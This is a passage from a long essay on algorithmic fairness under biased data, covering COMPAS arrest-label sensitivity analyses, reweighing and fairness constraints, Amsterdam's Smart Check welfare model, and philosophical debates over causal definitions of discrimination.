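because hidden reoffenders do not belong among the people who stayed out of trouble. The records do not reveal α₁, which could be anything from 0 to α, as long as enough defendants of each kind exist. The formula therefore gives a range.

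In ProPublica's data, COMPAS rated 23% of white defendants without a rearrest high risk. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 white defendants, 400 of whom were rearrested, that would be 138 of the other 600. If 120 of those 600 reoffended without being rearrested, 480 did not reoffend. The true false positive rate would then be 29% if COMPAS rated none of the 120 high risk (138 of 480), and 4% if it rated them all high risk (18 of 480).

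Fogliato and colleagues paid special attention to α = 0.12, which makes the reoffence rate of white defendants equal to the rearrest rate of Black defendants. At this value, the disparities were larger than the recorded ones for most values of α₁, even though the proof of a conflict depends on unequal rates. The gap in false positive rates narrows only if COMPAS rated fewer than 23% of the hidden reoffenders high risk. The gap in false negative rates (the share of reoffenders rated low risk) narrows only if it rated more than 52% of them high risk, so the two gaps cannot both narrow.

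The critics' finding of calibration was much easier to overturn. At α = 0.04, COMPAS could fail a standard test of calibration if the hidden reoffenders had certain scores, and at α = 0.07 it might fail whatever their scores. In another test, which compares rearrest rates score by score, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make COMPAS fail if they all had a score of 8 out of 10. When Fogliato and colleagues allowed at most 10% of the reoffenders at any score to be hidden, the number needed rose only to 30. Both numbers are worst cases, since they assume the hidden reoffenders have the scores that most affect the result.

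The same kind of error can also make a tool look worse than it is. Fogliato and colleagues built a second tool from records of everyone sentenced in Pennsylvania's criminal courts from 2004 to 2006. Judged by rearrests, it overestimated the risk of white offenders. But if 1,001 white reoffenders (6.9% of all white reoffenders) had escaped arrest, the tool could already be calibrated to actual reoffending. Lowering white offenders' scores to correct the overestimate would widen the racial gap, even though the error might be only in the police records.

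Among white defendants, COMPAS had a recorded AUC of about 0.69. AUC is a measure of overall accuracy, the probability that a random person who reoffends has a higher score than a random person who does not. With α = 0.12, their range for the true value runs from 0.51, barely better than chance, to 0.84.

### The same weakness in standard datasets

To check whether COMPAS was an unusual case, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, examined 14 datasets that researchers commonly use to test fairness methods, from areas such as credit, criminal justice and university admissions. They looked for label bias, selection bias and a less familiar problem, in which a firm's other policies change the outcome that its model predicts. For example, a bank that charges one group higher interest makes it harder for that group to repay. The bank's repayment records are then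 accurate but contain a difference that the bank created, and nobody could tell this from a file that omits the interest rates. Every dataset had at least one of the three problems, and about 60% had all of them.

Their method starts with a diagram of what influences what, including how errors enter the data. The analyst then sets a limit on the error, such as at most 5% wrong labels. A solver searches through every causal model that fits the diagram, the data and the limit, and returns the lowest and highest possible values of the fairness metric. The method reproduced the formulas for COMPAS without anyone deriving them by hand.

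Fawkes and colleagues trained three common types of model on the datasets and found that even small errors could make a fairness result meaningless. The errors affected demographic parity least, metrics that compare error rates more, and predictive parity, which compares how often positive predictions are correct, most. In one test, they trained a model to satisfy equalized odds on Adult, a dataset drawn from the US census. With at most 5% of labels wrong and 5% of people missing, the violation of equalized odds could be as large as the metric allows. This is again a worst case, and it does not mean that the model was close to that unfair.

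An analyst can narrow these ranges by making more assumptions. In the COMPAS analysis, when Fawkes and colleagues assumed that a defendant's features have no effect on whether the police record a reoffence, the range for the false negative rate shrank to a single value. This is because if the police catch reoffenders at random, the ones they catch are representative of the ones they miss. But this is a strong assumption, and it would be false if officers watched people with long criminal records more closely. Fawkes and colleagues warn that unrealistic assumptions can make sensitivity analysis "dangerously misleading", and recommend running it with few assumptions first to see which ones most affect the result.

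### The people police saw but did not stop

Police stop records contain nothing about people whom officers saw but did not stop, whereas the hiring files at least include applications from people who were rejected. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) show in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that bias in the decision to stop someone can hide bias in how officers treat that person afterward.

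Suppose officers see 1,000 white and 1,000 minority civilians in identical circumstances. In each group, 100 people are doing something serious. Officers stop all of them and use force on 20 from each group. They also stop another 100 minority civilians for minor behaviour that they would ignore in a white civilian, and use force on 5 of them. Officers therefore record force in 20 of 100 stops of white civilians (20%) and 25 of 200 stops of minority civilians (12.5%). An analyst would conclude that the police are harsher towards white civilians. In fact, 5 minority civilians experienced force because of their race and no white civilian did.

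Controlling for the time, place and recorded circumstances of each stop does not generally fix this. When officers stop a minority civilian, nobody can observe whether they would have stopped a white person in the same situation. As in the hiring example, the records mix cases that would have happened regardless of race with cases that would not, in unknown proportions.

Knox and colleagues reanalysed a 2019 study of force by New York police. If race had no effect on who was stopped, the records from 2003 to 2013 suggest that officers handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of their race. The corrected estimate is about 56,000. The correction also raises the estimated share of discriminatory incidents among uses of force against Black and Hispanic civilians from 10% to 39%.

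The correction requires an estimate of the share of stops of minority civilians that were discriminatory, which Knox and colleagues took from earlier research. For one table, they meant to use 32% for Black civilians and 35% for Hispanic civilians. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo reported in *Corrigendum* (2026) that a coding error had applied 35% to both groups. Fixing the error changed the numbers slightly but did not change the conclusions. A much lower estimate would have mattered, and the stop records could not have ruled one out without further assumptions.

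The method also assumes that, after accounting for recorded details, officers meet white and minority civilians in equivalent circumstances. Nobody can test this without data on people who were not stopped. Under the method's other assumptions, researchers could identify the average effect of race on force if they also knew how many white and how many minority civilians officers encountered in each kind of situation. Even then, the analysis would take as given the decision to send more officers to some neighbourhoods, which an auditor would have to look for in patrol orders.

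### Whether bounds make history unnecessary

An auditor does not always need the true history, because sometimes the conclusion is the same under every history that fits the data. For example, provided the assumptions hold, COMPAS's gaps in false positive and false negative rates cannot both be smaller than the recorded ones, however many white reoffenders the police missed. An auditor can establish this without studying the Broward County police.

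But those assumptions are themselves claims about the police. One is that police make no false arrests, but some New York officers planted drugs to meet quotas. When Fawkes and colleagues assumed instead that all errors in the COMPAS data were false convictions, they got different bounds.

With fewer assumptions, the bounds are often too wide to use. In the hiring example, the files alone are consistent with a recognition rate in group B anywhere from 0.24 to 2.8 times the rate in group A. If the auditor could assume that the managers recognised at least 80% of the suitable people in each group, the range would shrink to between 0.8 and 1.25. It would then follow that group B did contain a smaller share of suitable people, at most 83% of the share in group A. This conclusion depends on the 80% figure, which the auditor cannot get from the files.

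An auditor can use sensitivity analysis to estimate how much bias would matter, but not how much there was. The analysis can still make the historical question much narrower. For COMPAS's calibration, an investigator needs to know whether the share of defendants who reoffend without a rearrest is several percentage points higher among white defendants than among Black defendants, which does not require a complete history of policing in Broward County.

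How much unequal enforcement distorts arrest data probably depends on the type of crime. Fogliato and colleagues cite limited evidence that it plays little part in arrests for violent crime. For drug crime, they cite surveys in which white people were at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, even though Black people were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Evidence that a tool is calibrated is therefore easier to trust if the tool predicts only violent rearrests than if it counts every arrest. Patrol orders and arrest quotas could explain why the police missed more drug offences by white people, but researchers needed surveys to estimate how many they missed.

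## What happens when biased data are reweighted or constrained

A company that cannot find out whether its managers were biased can still reweight its training data or constrain its model, but whether the result is fairer depends on what the managers did.

### Reweighing the hiring records

Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, describe a method called *reweighing*. It compares how common each combination of group and label would be if the two were independent with how common it is in the data. A case in group g with label y gets the weight

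w(g, y) = P(g)·P(y) / P(g, y).

The hiring files cover 2,000 applicants, half from each group, and the managers labelled 30% of them "suitable". If labels were independent of group, 15% of all applicants would be in group A and labelled "suitable". The actual share is 18%, so each of these applicants gets a weight of 0.15/0.18, or about 0.83.

| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
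| Group A, "suitable" | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
| Group A, "unsuitable" | 640 | 1.09 | 700 |
| Group B, "suitable" | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Group B, "unsuitable" | 760 | 0.92 | 700 |

Both groups now have a rate of 30%. If 40% of each group was really suitable and the managers overlooked more people in group B, reweighing has correctly made the rates equal, but they are still too low. If the original counts were accurate, it has understated group A's rate and overstated group B's by six percentage points each. The weights are the same in both cases because the formula uses only the four counts.

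Kamiran and Calders state the assumptions behind their methods. They keep the overall rate at its recorded level because many decision-makers have a fixed number of loans or places to give. They also describe three different uses. In the first, companies have favoured white men for senior jobs. In the second, an interviewer in a hospital survey diagnoses anxiety more readily than her colleagues do. In the third, a bank uses ethnicity to guess whether an applicant's family could help with a mortgage, so its labels may be accurate. For the survey, they say that the method assumes the interviewers differ more than the patients do. Anyone who applies it there needs a reason to believe that. AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, describes reweighing as a way to "ensure fairness before classification", and a user sets it up by naming the privileged and unprivileged groups.

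Reweighing also leaves every label unchanged. The 160 suitable people whom the managers overlooked in group B are still labelled "unsuitable". If the features allow a model to reproduce the managers' labels exactly, it will do so whatever the weights, because the weights only change how much each error counts and the model makes no errors. Reweighing matters when the features do not distinguish the recognised people from the overlooked ones. Suppose the model's only inputs are an applicant's group and a test score that separates suitable from unsuitable people. Before reweighing, it will score suitable people at 0.90 in group A and 0.60 in group B. After reweighing, the scores are 0.87 and 0.67.

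Another of Kamiran and Calders's methods, *massaging*, does change labels. In the hiring files, it would relabel the 60 highest-ranked "unsuitable" people in group B as suitable and the 60 lowest-ranked "suitable" people in group A as unsuitable. If the managers never approved anyone unsuitable, all 60 new labels in group A would be wrong.

### When a constraint recovers the best model

Kamiran and Calders treat fairness as a trade-off with accuracy. By their formula, a model that matched every hiring label would have to change 6% of its predictions to approve equal shares of both groups while keeping the overall rate at 30%. But if the labels are biased, disagreeing with them could make a model more accurate about the true outcomes. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) proved that training on biased data with a fairness constraint can sometimes produce exactly the model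 that unbiased data would have produced.

The constraint, *equal opportunity*, is one half of equalized odds. It requires the model to approve the same share of positively labeled people in each group. Blum and Stangl assume that group A's data are accurate. They also assume that the best possible model approves the same share of each group, and that its decisions are wrong at random with the same probability η, below one half, in both groups. The groups therefore have equal base rates.

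Group B makes up a share r of the population, and its data suffer from two kinds of bias. True positives stay in the data with probability β_pos and true negatives with probability β_neg. Each remaining true positive is then mislabelled as negative with probability ν. With unlimited data, the model that makes the fewest errors on the biased labels while satisfying equal opportunity on them is the best model for the true outcomes, provided that

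(1−r)(1−2η) + r[(1−η)·β_pos·(1−2ν) − η·β_neg] > 0

(1−r)(1−2η) + r[(1−η)·β_neg − η·β_pos·(1−2ν)] > 0.

A model that rejects everyone does better on the biased data if the first inequality fails, as does a model that approves everyone if the second fails. Both inequalities hold for any amount of these biases if group B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third.

Suppose 3,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs. Half of each group have features that look promising. Of these promising applicants, 80% are suitable, compared with 20% of the rest. The managers who label the applicants judge group A correctly but label a random half of the suitable people in group B as unsuitable. Among the 500 promising applicants in group B, 400 are suitable but only 200 are labeled suitable. Ordinary training would reject all 500, because rejecting them contradicts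 200 labels, while approving them contradicts 300.

Equal opportunity prevents this. A model that rejected everyone in group B would have to reject everyone in group A too, which would remove 100 errors in group B but add 900 in group A. The best model, which approves the promising people in both groups, satisfies the constraint because it approves 80% of the people labelled "suitable" in each group (1,200 of 1,500 in group A and 200 of 250 in group B).

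This is a serious argument against the need for a practice audit, since the company never has to estimate how many people its managers overlooked. But the company does have to know what kind of bias the data contain, because similar interventions fail on the same data. Equalized odds, unlike equal opportunity, requires equal false positive rates. Measured against the labels, the best model's false positive rates are 20% in group A and 40% in group B, where many of the apparent mistakes are suitable people whom the managers overlooked. Equalized odds would therefore rule out the best model. If the only problem were that some of group B's suitable people were missing from the files, equalized odds would work as well as equal opportunity.

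Blum and Stangl consider demographic parity inadequate. In their example, half of each group is suitable, but half of group B's suitable people are missing from the data. The best model therefore approves half of group A and only a third of group B in the data, while demographic parity requires equal rates. This objection depends on people being missing. In the example with 4,000 applicants, nobody is missing, and demographic parity would also lead to the best model. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, give further conditions under which demographic parity works.

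Blum and Stangl also examine a form of reweighting that takes group A's rate as correct and raises the weight of positive cases in group B until the rates match. For the original hiring files this weight would be 1.78, and both groups would end up at 36%, compared with 30% under Kamiran and Calders's formula. Blum and Stangl's method corrects for missing positives or for mislabelling, but it can fail when the data have several biases at once. Suppose a quarter of each group is suitable, including 300 of the 1,200 people in group B. The files omit two thirds of the 900 unsuitable people, and the managers mislabel half of the suitable ones. Of the 600 people left, 150 are labelled "suitable", which is again a quarter, so there is no gap to correct and reweighting changes nothing. With slightly more mislabelling, training would reject everyone in group B. Equal opportunity would still recover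 the best model.

The theorem relies on two assumptions that the company cannot check in its own files. The first is that the groups have equal base rates, which is much like assuming "we're all equal". Blum and Stangl defend it for cases such as crimes that groups commit at similar rates but are arrested for at very different rates, where the evidence of similar rates comes from outside the police records. The second is that the managers overlooked suitable people at random. If they instead overlooked people from certain colleges, and the files list colleges, a model could copy every label and still satisfy equal opportunity.

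Sharma and Deshpande showed that Blum and Stangl's inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient. They extended the result to cases where the best model's error rate varies from person to person, and to any data distribution if the model can make no prediction in uncertain cases. But they warn that real historical bias results from complex interactions over time, which such simple models of bias cannot represent accurately.

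### Experiments with known bias

Researchers can test these methods by starting with labels they trust and deliberately corrupting some of them. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, cite earlier experiments on synthetic data in which fairness interventions made models more accurate on unbiased data, as Blum and Stangl's theorem would suggest. They add that researchers still have a poor understanding of which methods work under which circumstances.

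The amount of bias in the data matters. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compares methods on UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, at bias levels of 20% and 40%.

| Method | Accuracy, 20% bias | Equalized odds gap, 20% bias | Accuracy, 40% bias | Equalized odds gap, 40% bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.848 | 0.088 | 0.770 | 0.291 |
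| FairBatch | 0.803 | 0.123 | 0.721 | 0.294 |
| FERM | 0.843 | 0.095 | 0.780 | 0.296 |

FairBatch and FERM are designed to reduce such gaps, but neither did better than ordinary training on this metric at either level. *Navigating Towards Fairness with Data Selection* (2024) used the same two levels of bias on other face photographs. There, the existing methods worked well at the lower level but not at the higher one, and one rule for selecting training examples did worse than random selection. Both papers introduced new methods, which created some incentive to choose tests on which the older ones struggle.

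A company with biased labels may also be unable to tell which method worked. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) compares five ways of choosing which additional cases to label for a model that predicts income. A method called uncertainty sampling had the smallest accuracy gap between men and women when judged by the biased labels, but the largest when judged by the correct ones. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) found a similar reversal in models that trace the outlines of objects, using biased labels that left out part of each object. When label errors were checked against clean outlines instead of the biased ones, the apparent type of error inverted and the direction of the bias became much clearer.

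Equal data do not guarantee an equal model either. Kamiran and Calders expected that a model trained on data without a gap would probably make decisions without one. *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) gives a counterexample with two women and two men. One woman and one man have high incomes, but only the high-income woman has a high performance rating. A model that predicts income from the rating is right about three of the four people, but it predicts a high income for one of the women and neither of the men.

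They then produced versions of four real datasets with a smaller gap in favourable outcomes between the sexes, and trained five common types of model on each. In the altered version of Adult, the census dataset, the gap was 0.7 percentage points, but the models' predictions had gaps of 9 to 25 points. In the German credit data, the gap fell from 14 points in the data to at most 5 in the predictions. In the other two datasets, it barely changed.

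Liu and colleagues conclude that discrimination in a model and in its training data are independent. This is true in that neither guarantees the other, but the data can still influence the model. They also prove that a model that makes no errors has exactly the same gap as its data. If a model does make errors, the gap depends on which people it misclassifies, and an auditor can find that out only by testing the model's own decisions.

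### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on real welfare decisions. Caseworkers review each benefit application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. According to figures from a city official, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019, the city began designing an algorithm, Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find a higher share of faulty applications and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

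The city gave model code and aggregate test results to Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that had also examined a welfare algorithm in Rotterdam. Smart Check used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and its designers tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. The model's design let people see how each feature affected the score, and it flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

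Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations. More than 50% of the training cases were labeled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they screened. The city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation.

The city chose to measure fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation harms the person investigated. In 2022, it ran the first model on about eleven months of recent applications, and staff re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western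 one. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

The city also tested its caseworkers, which is rare. They showed the opposite pattern and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. Among "investigation worthy" cases, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, it did the reverse. When the city tested the new model on the same applications, the difference in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap widened. The city had not looked at parenthood in its own analysis. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

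In a 2023 pilot, the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. Lighthouse reported that the bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The model also led to more investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

That November, the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project. The project's manager said the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination. The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. The national Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry now lists Smart Check as out of use. The entry still includes the pre-pilot finding that the model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

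The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the pilot's final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse reports that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not compare the model's biases with the caseworkers' on the same applications.

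### Possible reasons for the reversal

Reweighting by nationality probably does not explain the reversal between men and women. The city did not try to correct the gender gap, and Lighthouse found that the reweighted model still had the gap when tested on the earlier applications. The same model then had the opposite gap in the pilot, so something other than the weights must have changed.

Lighthouse thinks the threshold was too low, which would explain why the model flagged too many people. About half the applicants in the training data needed an investigation. If 7% of all applicants did, and they differed from other applicants in the same ways as in the training data, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of only about 9%. Raising the threshold would have reduced the number of investigations. It could also have changed the gaps between groups, if one group had more people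 with scores just above 0.56, but Lighthouse considers the new bias harder to explain than the excess of flags.

The applicants may also have changed, since the earlier test covered people who applied in 2021 and early 2022, or the investigators may have judged them differently. A flag counts as "wrongful" when an investigator disagrees with the model, so if "investigation worthy" is a matter of opinion, the measured bias can reverse without any change in the model or the applicants.

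The reversal between men and women could also be due to chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean it wrongly flagged 88 women and 72 men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five, which is consistent with the city's view that the analysis was inconclusive. The aggregate results are not enough to determine which of these explanations is right, and European data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual cases.

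The results for the caseworkers suggest that the practice behind a model's data can be a poor guide to the model's bias. Caseworkers wrongly flagged too many women and Dutch nationals, while the first model had the opposite bias. An auditor who knew only about the caseworkers' bias would probably have expected the model to share it.

A plausible reason is that the model learned from the results of investigations, which covered only people caseworkers had already sent to an investigator. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants on weaker grounds, fewer of those investigations would have found anything, and the model would have learned to treat features typical of Dutch applicants as signs of lower risk. Lighthouse's figures for the original model imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in its test data were "investigation worthy", compared with 60% of the others. But harsher judgments of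 non-Dutch applicants by investigators, or a real difference in the number of faulty applications, could have produced the same figures. To choose between these explanations, an auditor would have to know how caseworkers selected people and how investigators judged them, and would still have to test the model to see what it had learned.

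## Discrimination explained by institutions and their norms

The case for a practice audit in Amsterdam is epistemic. Some philosophers and legal scholars also defend the conceptual claim that nobody can say what counts as discrimination without describing the institutions and norms that sort people into groups. If they are right, even an auditor with perfectly accurate data would have to know something about the society the data came from.

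### Changing one trait and holding the rest fixed

By the usual definition of discrimination, a bank discriminates if it rejects an applicant but would have approved the same person with a different race and everything else unchanged. This definition does not mention institutions. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls it the *counterfactual causal model*. She considers it the leading conception of discrimination in law and social science, and she thinks it is wrong.

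The model sets a high standard of proof. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) describes a National Academy of Sciences report on US policing that acknowledged abundant research on racial disparities but found there was often little quantitative data on whether race influenced policing "in a causal sense".

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed diagrams and equations that make this kind of causal question precise. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) discusses at length one of his examples, graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women, but the gap disappeared within departments. Women had applied more often to departments with few places per applicant.

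A university can admit men at a higher rate than women even if each department admits both at the same rate. Suppose maths admits 50% of its applicants and history 20%, regardless of sex. If 80% of men and 50% of women apply to maths, and the rest apply to history, the university admits 40 + 4 = 44% of men and 25 + 10 = 35% of women.

Let S be an applicant's sex, D the department and A the decision. The causal model has two equations, D = f(S) and A = g(S, D). Write do(S=s) for setting an applicant's sex to s while leaving the rest of the model alone, for example by changing what the application form says. The *controlled direct effect* of sex in department d is then

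P(A=1 | do(S=male), do(D=d)) − P(A=1 | do(S=female), do(D=d)).

In the example, the direct effect is zero for both departments, so the entire gap of nine percentage points comes from applicants' choice of department. Pearl interprets the direct effect as intentional discrimination, so by that test the imaginary university did not discriminate.

The calculation assumes *modularity*, meaning each equation describes a mechanism that could be changed without affecting the others. For example, if everyone had to apply to maths, the equation for admissions would stay the same.

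### Whether sex can be separated from its effects

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that modularity fails for sex and race. A cause exists independently of its effect, as when someone throws a rock and a window breaks. In a *constitutive* relation, one thing is part of what makes another thing what it is, as hydrogen and oxygen are parts of water. They begin with the example of religion. Belief in the Pope's authority is arguably part of what makes Catholicism what it is. An individual Catholic can reject that belief, but if the whole Church did, Catholicism would be a different religion and might affect people's lives differently. It therefore makes little sense to estimate the effect of being Catholic while holding the Pope, Sunday Mass and the resurrection fixed.

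In their view, the choice of department is related to sex in a similar way. "Math is a male-y thing", as they put it, because more men than women apply to maths departments and because decision-makers associate maths with men. Such facts are part of what it means to be a man or a woman in this society. Pearl's calculation treats them as effects of sex and holds them fixed, so it leaves out part of what it was supposed to measure.

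Their best argument uses an example about earlobes. Suppose an admissions officer rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. This is irrational and unkind, but it is not the same kind of wrong as sexism, because earlobes make no difference to the rest of a person's life. Now suppose that schools also steer children with attached earlobes away from maths. Rejecting them would begin to look like discrimination because the social facts have changed, although the direct effect of earlobes on admission, which is calculated with those facts held fixed, could be the same as before.

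Kohler-Hausmann makes a similar argument about race. She holds that racial categories in the United States came from centuries of practices, including slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregated housing and schools. She calls discrimination a *thick ethical concept*, one that both describes and evaluates an act, as "cruel" does. Applying it requires an account of the practices that make up the racial category and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices.

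Even a simple count may depend on such an account. Kohler-Hausmann describes a case in which the US Department of Justice accused a North Carolina sheriff of targeting Latinos. To set a benchmark for the sheriff's stops, the department's expert had two observers sit in parked cars and count traffic violations by drivers who looked Hispanic. In 2015, the judge excluded the study because the observers had no stated standard for who was Hispanic, and he ruled that the department had not proved its case.

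These arguments require less history than they may seem to. Constitutive relations hold at a particular moment, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann distinguish what Catholicism consists of from the events that produced it. A survey could show that people today associate maths with men without tracing how the association began. With training data, however, the relevant moment is when the institution made its decisions. To judge whether Berkeley's admissions in the 1970s were discriminatory, we have to know what it meant for a woman to apply to maths at that time, which is now a historical question. But most of the answer concerns American society, and the university's old memos would contain only a small part of it.

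### Changing the signal of race

Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, defends causal tests without assuming that race is biological. His main example is a 2004 experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, who sent employers similar résumés with randomly assigned names that were stereotypically Black or white. The names affected how often employers called back. The experiment changed a *signal* of race, not anyone's race, by giving the applicant the name they might have had if they were of another race.

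Weinberger compares this to selling a painting. An original is worth more than a near-perfect forgery only because of social conventions, and nobody can turn a forgery into an original. But one can change the signal by describing an original as a forgery, then see how much less buyers offer. This would show that authenticity affects the price even though it is a social matter.

Weinberger makes the same point about a society Kohler-Hausmann imagined, in which Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement to let them pass. She argues that an anthropologist who studied only the effect of capes would miss the hierarchy. Weinberger agrees that lending a commoner a cape would not explain the hierarchy or show that it was wrong, but he argues that it would still be a good test of whether people treat Royals differently. He adds that laws against discrimination depend on such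 tests, because a court has to distinguish an employer who rejects someone because of their race from one who rejects them out of personal dislike.

Weinberger's method works best when there is only one signal to change. After the first presidential debate of 2016, some academics staged a play in which a man repeated Hillary Clinton's words and gestures and a woman repeated Donald Trump's. Many in the audience reacted more negatively to the male Clinton than they had to the real one. This might not show that viewers had not held Clinton's gender against her, because people interpret a smile differently on a man and a woman. A better test might have had the male Clinton smile less, and might also have had to change his posture, his tone and much else. Weinberger accepts that when the list of signals has no clear end, the causal question no longer has a clear meaning. He also accepts that his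 method cannot separate the influence of race from that of class.

A credit model is probably more like the debate than like the résumés. It may never receive an applicant's name, but postcode, employer and years in the current job each reveal something about race. An engineer who wanted to change the signal of race would have to decide which of these to change. Experimenting on the model also wouldn't directly show anything about the loan officers who produced its labels, and nobody can send those officers new applications.

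Old records sometimes allow a similar test without a new experiment. Weinberger describes a 2006 study by Jeffrey Grogger and Greg Ridgeway that compared the racial disparity in traffic stops by day and by night, on the assumption that officers cannot see a driver's race in the dark. If the disparity is greater by day, officers are probably using race to decide whom to stop. Someone who knows enough about how officers make stops still has to judge whether the assumption is true.

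The two sides are closer than they first appear, because both rely on normative assumptions to identify discrimination. In Weinberger's simplest model of hiring, race affects the decision both directly and through qualifications, and only the direct path counts as discrimination. He calls it a normative assumption that an employer who considers those qualifications does not thereby discriminate. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue in *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters* that every empirical test of discrimination depends on a theory of what race is and a theory of fair treatment, but they deny that such tests are impossible or misguided. An experiment can therefore show that a name changed a decision, but the experimenter needs to know something about society to choose the name, and must make a moral judgment about what to hold fixed.

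### How much of the institution to include

If discrimination depends on social facts, an auditor has to decide how many of them to consider. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) defines the *framing trap* as failing to model the whole system in which fairness is supposed to hold. In the *algorithmic frame*, engineers take the data as given and ask how well the model fits them. In the *data frame*, they also examine the inputs and outputs, for example by comparing error rates between groups. The *sociotechnical frame* adds the people and institutions around the model.

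Selbst and colleagues give the example of a tool that advises judges on which defendants to release before trial. Suppose it recommends detaining 30% of both Black and white defendants. If judges override half of these recommendations for white defendants but only a fifth for Black defendants, the court detains 15% of white defendants and 24% of Black defendants. The court's decisions then violate demographic parity even though the tool's recommendations satisfy it. Selbst and colleagues conclude that fairness is a property of systems such as criminal justice and employment, and that attributing it to the software alone is a category error.

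"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" points out that legal fairness depends on procedure as well as outcomes. Firing someone because of race is illegal, while firing the same person for another reason may be legal. This supports explaining discrimination by institutions and their norms, because a list of outcomes cannot settle whether an employer was fair. It does not show how far back an audit should go. The paper describes a "framing trap", the mistake of evaluating a tool apart from the social system around it, which includes the judges who act on a risk score after the tool produces it. The same reasoning could extend back to the police who made the arrests in the training data, and then to the legislators who wrote the drug laws, but the framing trap includes no rule for where to stop.

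Engineers still tend to define fairness by outcomes. Valença and de Souza Santos (2026), in *Fairness Across Fields*, compared 45 literature reviews from software engineering with 25 papers from the humanities and social sciences. All 45 reviews defined fairness as the absence of discrimination in how results are distributed, although 19 also mentioned how decisions are made. The other papers emphasised history, structural inequality and power. The contrast is partly due to how the papers were selected, because the humanities search excluded papers that did not discuss the social impact of technology.

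An audit that includes the institution can still miss most of what these critics care about. *Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) draws on the legal scholar Alan Freeman, who argued in 1978 that US courts treated discrimination as the misconduct of identifiable individuals. Victims had to isolate a blameworthy person and a narrow chain of cause and effect, and courts did not address wider social conditions. Hoffmann argues that researchers working on fair algorithms repeat this mistake when they blame "bad data" or a "bad algorithm" instead of a "bad actor".

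A practice audit could overlook discrimination that comes from institutions and their norms. An auditor who finds a bank's instruction to delay applications from four postcodes can name the managers responsible and correct the files, but might then treat every remaining difference between the postcodes as neutral. But a search for particular wrongdoing can produce strong evidence. A general account of structural racism would not have identified the false police reports in Chicago.

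Gangadharan and Niklas (2019), in *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination*, think researchers pay too much attention to technology. They interviewed 30 people from 28 European civil society organisations, mostly about human rights and social issues. In four pilot interviews, people did not understand or identify with the terms "algorithmic discrimination" and "data-driven discrimination", so the researchers changed their questions. Many groups "see through" technology, treating it as one of several ways institutions mistreat people they already mistreat. The sample was small and the researchers found some participants through others, so the study is weak evidence of how common this view is. But the interviews do suggest that auditing a dataset in isolation could miss how the same agency mistreats the same people in its offices, where no model is involved.

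Gangadharan and Niklas analyse such cases using the philosopher Nancy Fraser's distinction between unequal distribution of wealth, lack of respect for a group, and exclusion from political decisions. Most fairness metrics concern how a model distributes benefits or errors, so they address at most part of the problem.

Kasirzadeh (2022) makes a related argument in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young. For Young, *structural injustice* exists when social processes put large groups under a systematic threat of domination, or deprive them of the means to develop their abilities, while giving others more opportunities. It usually results from many people pursuing their own goals within accepted rules, so there may be nobody to blame.

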